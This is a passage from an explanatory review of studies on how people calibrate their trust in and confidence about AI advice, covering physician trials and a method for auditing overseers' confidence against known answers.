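The adaptive version gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was 4 or below, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was 9 or 10. Each reduced the mistakes associated with that level of trust, both among doctors and among members of the public answering science questions. Doctors who saw the supporting reasons every time made worse decisions than those who never saw them, so the timing seems to matter. In a test with a real language model on the science questions, people with very low or very high trust made the right final choice in 67.8%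 of their disagreements with the adaptive model, compared with 58.4% without the adaptation. A forced ten-second pause also helped when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" had no effect when trust was low.

These comparisons are less reliable than they seem. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups, but the explanations could change people's trust and therefore which later problems counted as low-trust or high-trust. Each group also had only about 20 doctors.

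The method needs an honest trust rating after every case, and people must find out quickly whether the AI was right. When the researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour, their best estimate had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust people reported. They asked people how confident they were in each answer before and after the advice, but analysed decisions rather than calibration. Those ratings would be worth checking for calibration, because a person who hears only arguments against her current level of trust might make better choices and still be unable to tell which of them are right.

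### Making someone responsible

People might also answer more carefully, and report their confidence more carefully, if they know they will be held accountable. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a four-arm trial that tested this and analysed the results of 96 physicians, 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise their diagnosis if it differed from the advice.

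One group read that the physician bore full responsibility, and another read that the physician and the AI shared it equally. When participants in a third, "dynamic" group disagreed with the AI, they were prompted to verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision. The control group read nothing about responsibility.

| Group | Final accuracy | Published calibration figure (lower is better) | Implied mean confidence |
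|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 0.150 | 74% |
| Full responsibility | 60% | 0.193 | 79% |
| Equal responsibility | 50% | 0.383 | 88% |
| Prompts at disagreements | 72% | 0.040 | 76% |

The prompts improved both accuracy (p = 0.004) and calibration (p = 0.003). Equal responsibility made calibration much worse, and full responsibility had no detectable effect on accuracy or calibration.

Liu and Wu define calibration as the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, but their figures make more sense as mean confidence minus accuracy, or overconfidence, and the last column of the table assumes this. If they took the absolute difference for each answer, 0.040 would mean that physicians were almost certain of every right answer and had almost no confidence in any wrong one. If they took it from each physician's averages, luck alone would produce a gap of about 0.1 over ten cases,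 even for a perfectly calibrated person. On the overconfidence reading, the prompts hardly changed how confident physicians were, and calibration improved because physicians were right more often.

It is also uncertain whether the division of responsibility caused the difference between the groups. According to the article, the groups differed only in how they divided responsibility, but according to the registered protocol of the same title, the dynamic group also saw the AI's confidence level. Seeing that level, or simply being told to check, could have caused the difference instead.

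Another limitation matters more for overseers: when a physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's, the program moved to the next case without asking for a new confidence rating. The trial therefore couldn't measure any confidence that physicians gained from agreement, including agreement on a wrong diagnosis. A prompt that appears only when the physician and the AI disagree also won't appear when both make the same wrong diagnosis.

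The researchers preregistered their plan online before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. They warn that people may start to ignore the prompts with repeated use, and ten cases are too few to find out whether they do.

### Feedback on outcomes

Good feedback on outcomes should in principle correct both misplaced trust and misplaced confidence. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, show how such feedback can fail. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

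| | Drug works: "high" patients | Drug works: "low" patients | Drug useless: "high" patients | Drug useless: "low" patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness (0 to 100) | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
| Correct effectiveness | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

After seeing 60 results, physicians still thought the drug worked better in the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second experiment, they also thought an ineffective drug worked.

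The physicians' own choices shaped the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to most "high" patients, so about 19 of those 30 recovered. They withheld it from nearly half of the "low" patients, so only about 14 did. Anyone who remembered how often each group recovered would have concluded that the AI was right. To judge the drug properly, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients, but she left only about three "high" patients untreated. She could still have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often under both labels, but only by keeping separate counts in her head.

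Vinas and colleagues' experiments left out much of what physicians normally know about a patient, and nobody told the participants how well the AI had performed before. The experiments also measured beliefs about a drug and did not collect confidence ratings. But they explain why feedback worked so much better in Li and Steyvers' experiment with coloured dots. There, participants learned after every round whether they had judged the AI correctly, whatever they had chosen. The physicians saw outcomes and had to work out for themselves that the AI was wrong.

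If a project investigates only the labels that overseers reject, they will learn about their false alarms but never about the mistakes they accepted. Useful feedback has to cover a random sample of all their answers, show whether they and the AI were each right, and include running totals.

### Auditing confidence against known answers

A project can measure how trustworthy its overseers' confidence is by mixing in items whose answers it already knows. Those answers must come from people or tests that the AI did not influence. The items must include some that the AI gets wrong, and its errors should be real mistakes of the kinds it usually makes. Beck and colleagues' annotators caught swapped digits much more often than misapplied rules, so an audit containing mostly swapped digits would make oversight look far better than it is.

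The number of AI-wrong items limits what the audit can show. For an accuracy of *p* measured on *n* independent items, the 95% interval extends on either side by roughly:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

When accuracy is near 50%, 40 items that the AI got wrong give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so 160 give about 8 points. If the AI is wrong on 5% of items, a random sample needs about 800 items to include 40 of its errors.

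Deliberately selecting known errors takes less work, but overseers who see an unusual number of mistakes may become more suspicious than usual. Spreading the errors over several weeks of ordinary work avoids this. The project team must then weight the results to match the AI's normal error rate before calculating overall accuracy.

When five people judge the same 40 items, their results are correlated because some mistakes fool nearly everyone. If the correlation between two people's results on the same item is 0.3, the 200 judgments are worth about 91 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

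The project should then score confidence separately for the items the AI got right and those it got wrong, because a single average can look good when the AI is usually right. The most useful comparison is between people's confidence when they correctly agree with the AI and their confidence when they accept its mistakes. This comparison shows whether reviewing low-confidence answers can find those mistakes.

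The last step is to fit a correction that turns stated confidence into expected accuracy. A simple version is:

Log odds of being right = *a* + *b* × log odds of stated confidence

*a* moves all the answers up or down, and *b* stretches or shrinks the differences between them. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, a stated confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). A project needs to cap answers of 100% at, say, 99%, since their log odds are infinite. It should also test the correction on audit items that it didn't use to fit *a* and *b*.

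Each condition needs its own correction, because 90% confidence from someone working alone may mean something different from 90% with an AI suggestion on the screen. If overseers record a first answer, the project can also fit separate corrections for answers that matched the AI's from the start and answers that people changed. It can't fit separate corrections for items the AI got right and items it got wrong, because in ordinary work nobody knows which items those are. Within a condition, the correction can repair calibration but not discrimination, because as long as *b* is positive, the answers keep the same order of confidence and the AUROC stays the same.

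A correction also goes out of date when the AI's accuracy changes. Suppose overseers report 90% confidence on 60% of the items the AI gets right, and are correct on 95% of those. They also report 90% confidence on 50% of the items the AI gets wrong, but are correct on only 25% of those. Their overall accuracy when they report 90% confidence then depends on how often the AI is right.

| AI's accuracy | Actual accuracy of answers given at 90% |
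|---|---|
| 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 92% |

The overseers behave identically in all three rows. A project that fitted its correction when the AI was right 80% of the time would correct every 90% confidence report to 83%. If the AI's accuracy then fell to 60% because the cases got harder, the corrected figure would be 13 points too high, even though neither the software nor the people had changed. A new model could also make the correction inaccurate if it made fewer mistakes but they were harder to spot. The 25% in the example would then fall, and the gain from a more accurate AI would be smaller than the table implies.

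For this reason, the project should keep adding known items after the first audit and refit the correction whenever it changes the model, the display or the source of its cases. In the example, 83% of 50 new audit answers given at 90% confidence should be correct, give or take about 10 points. If only 70% were correct, the project would have good reason to stop using the old correction and send more of the confident answers for review until it had enough new items to fit another.
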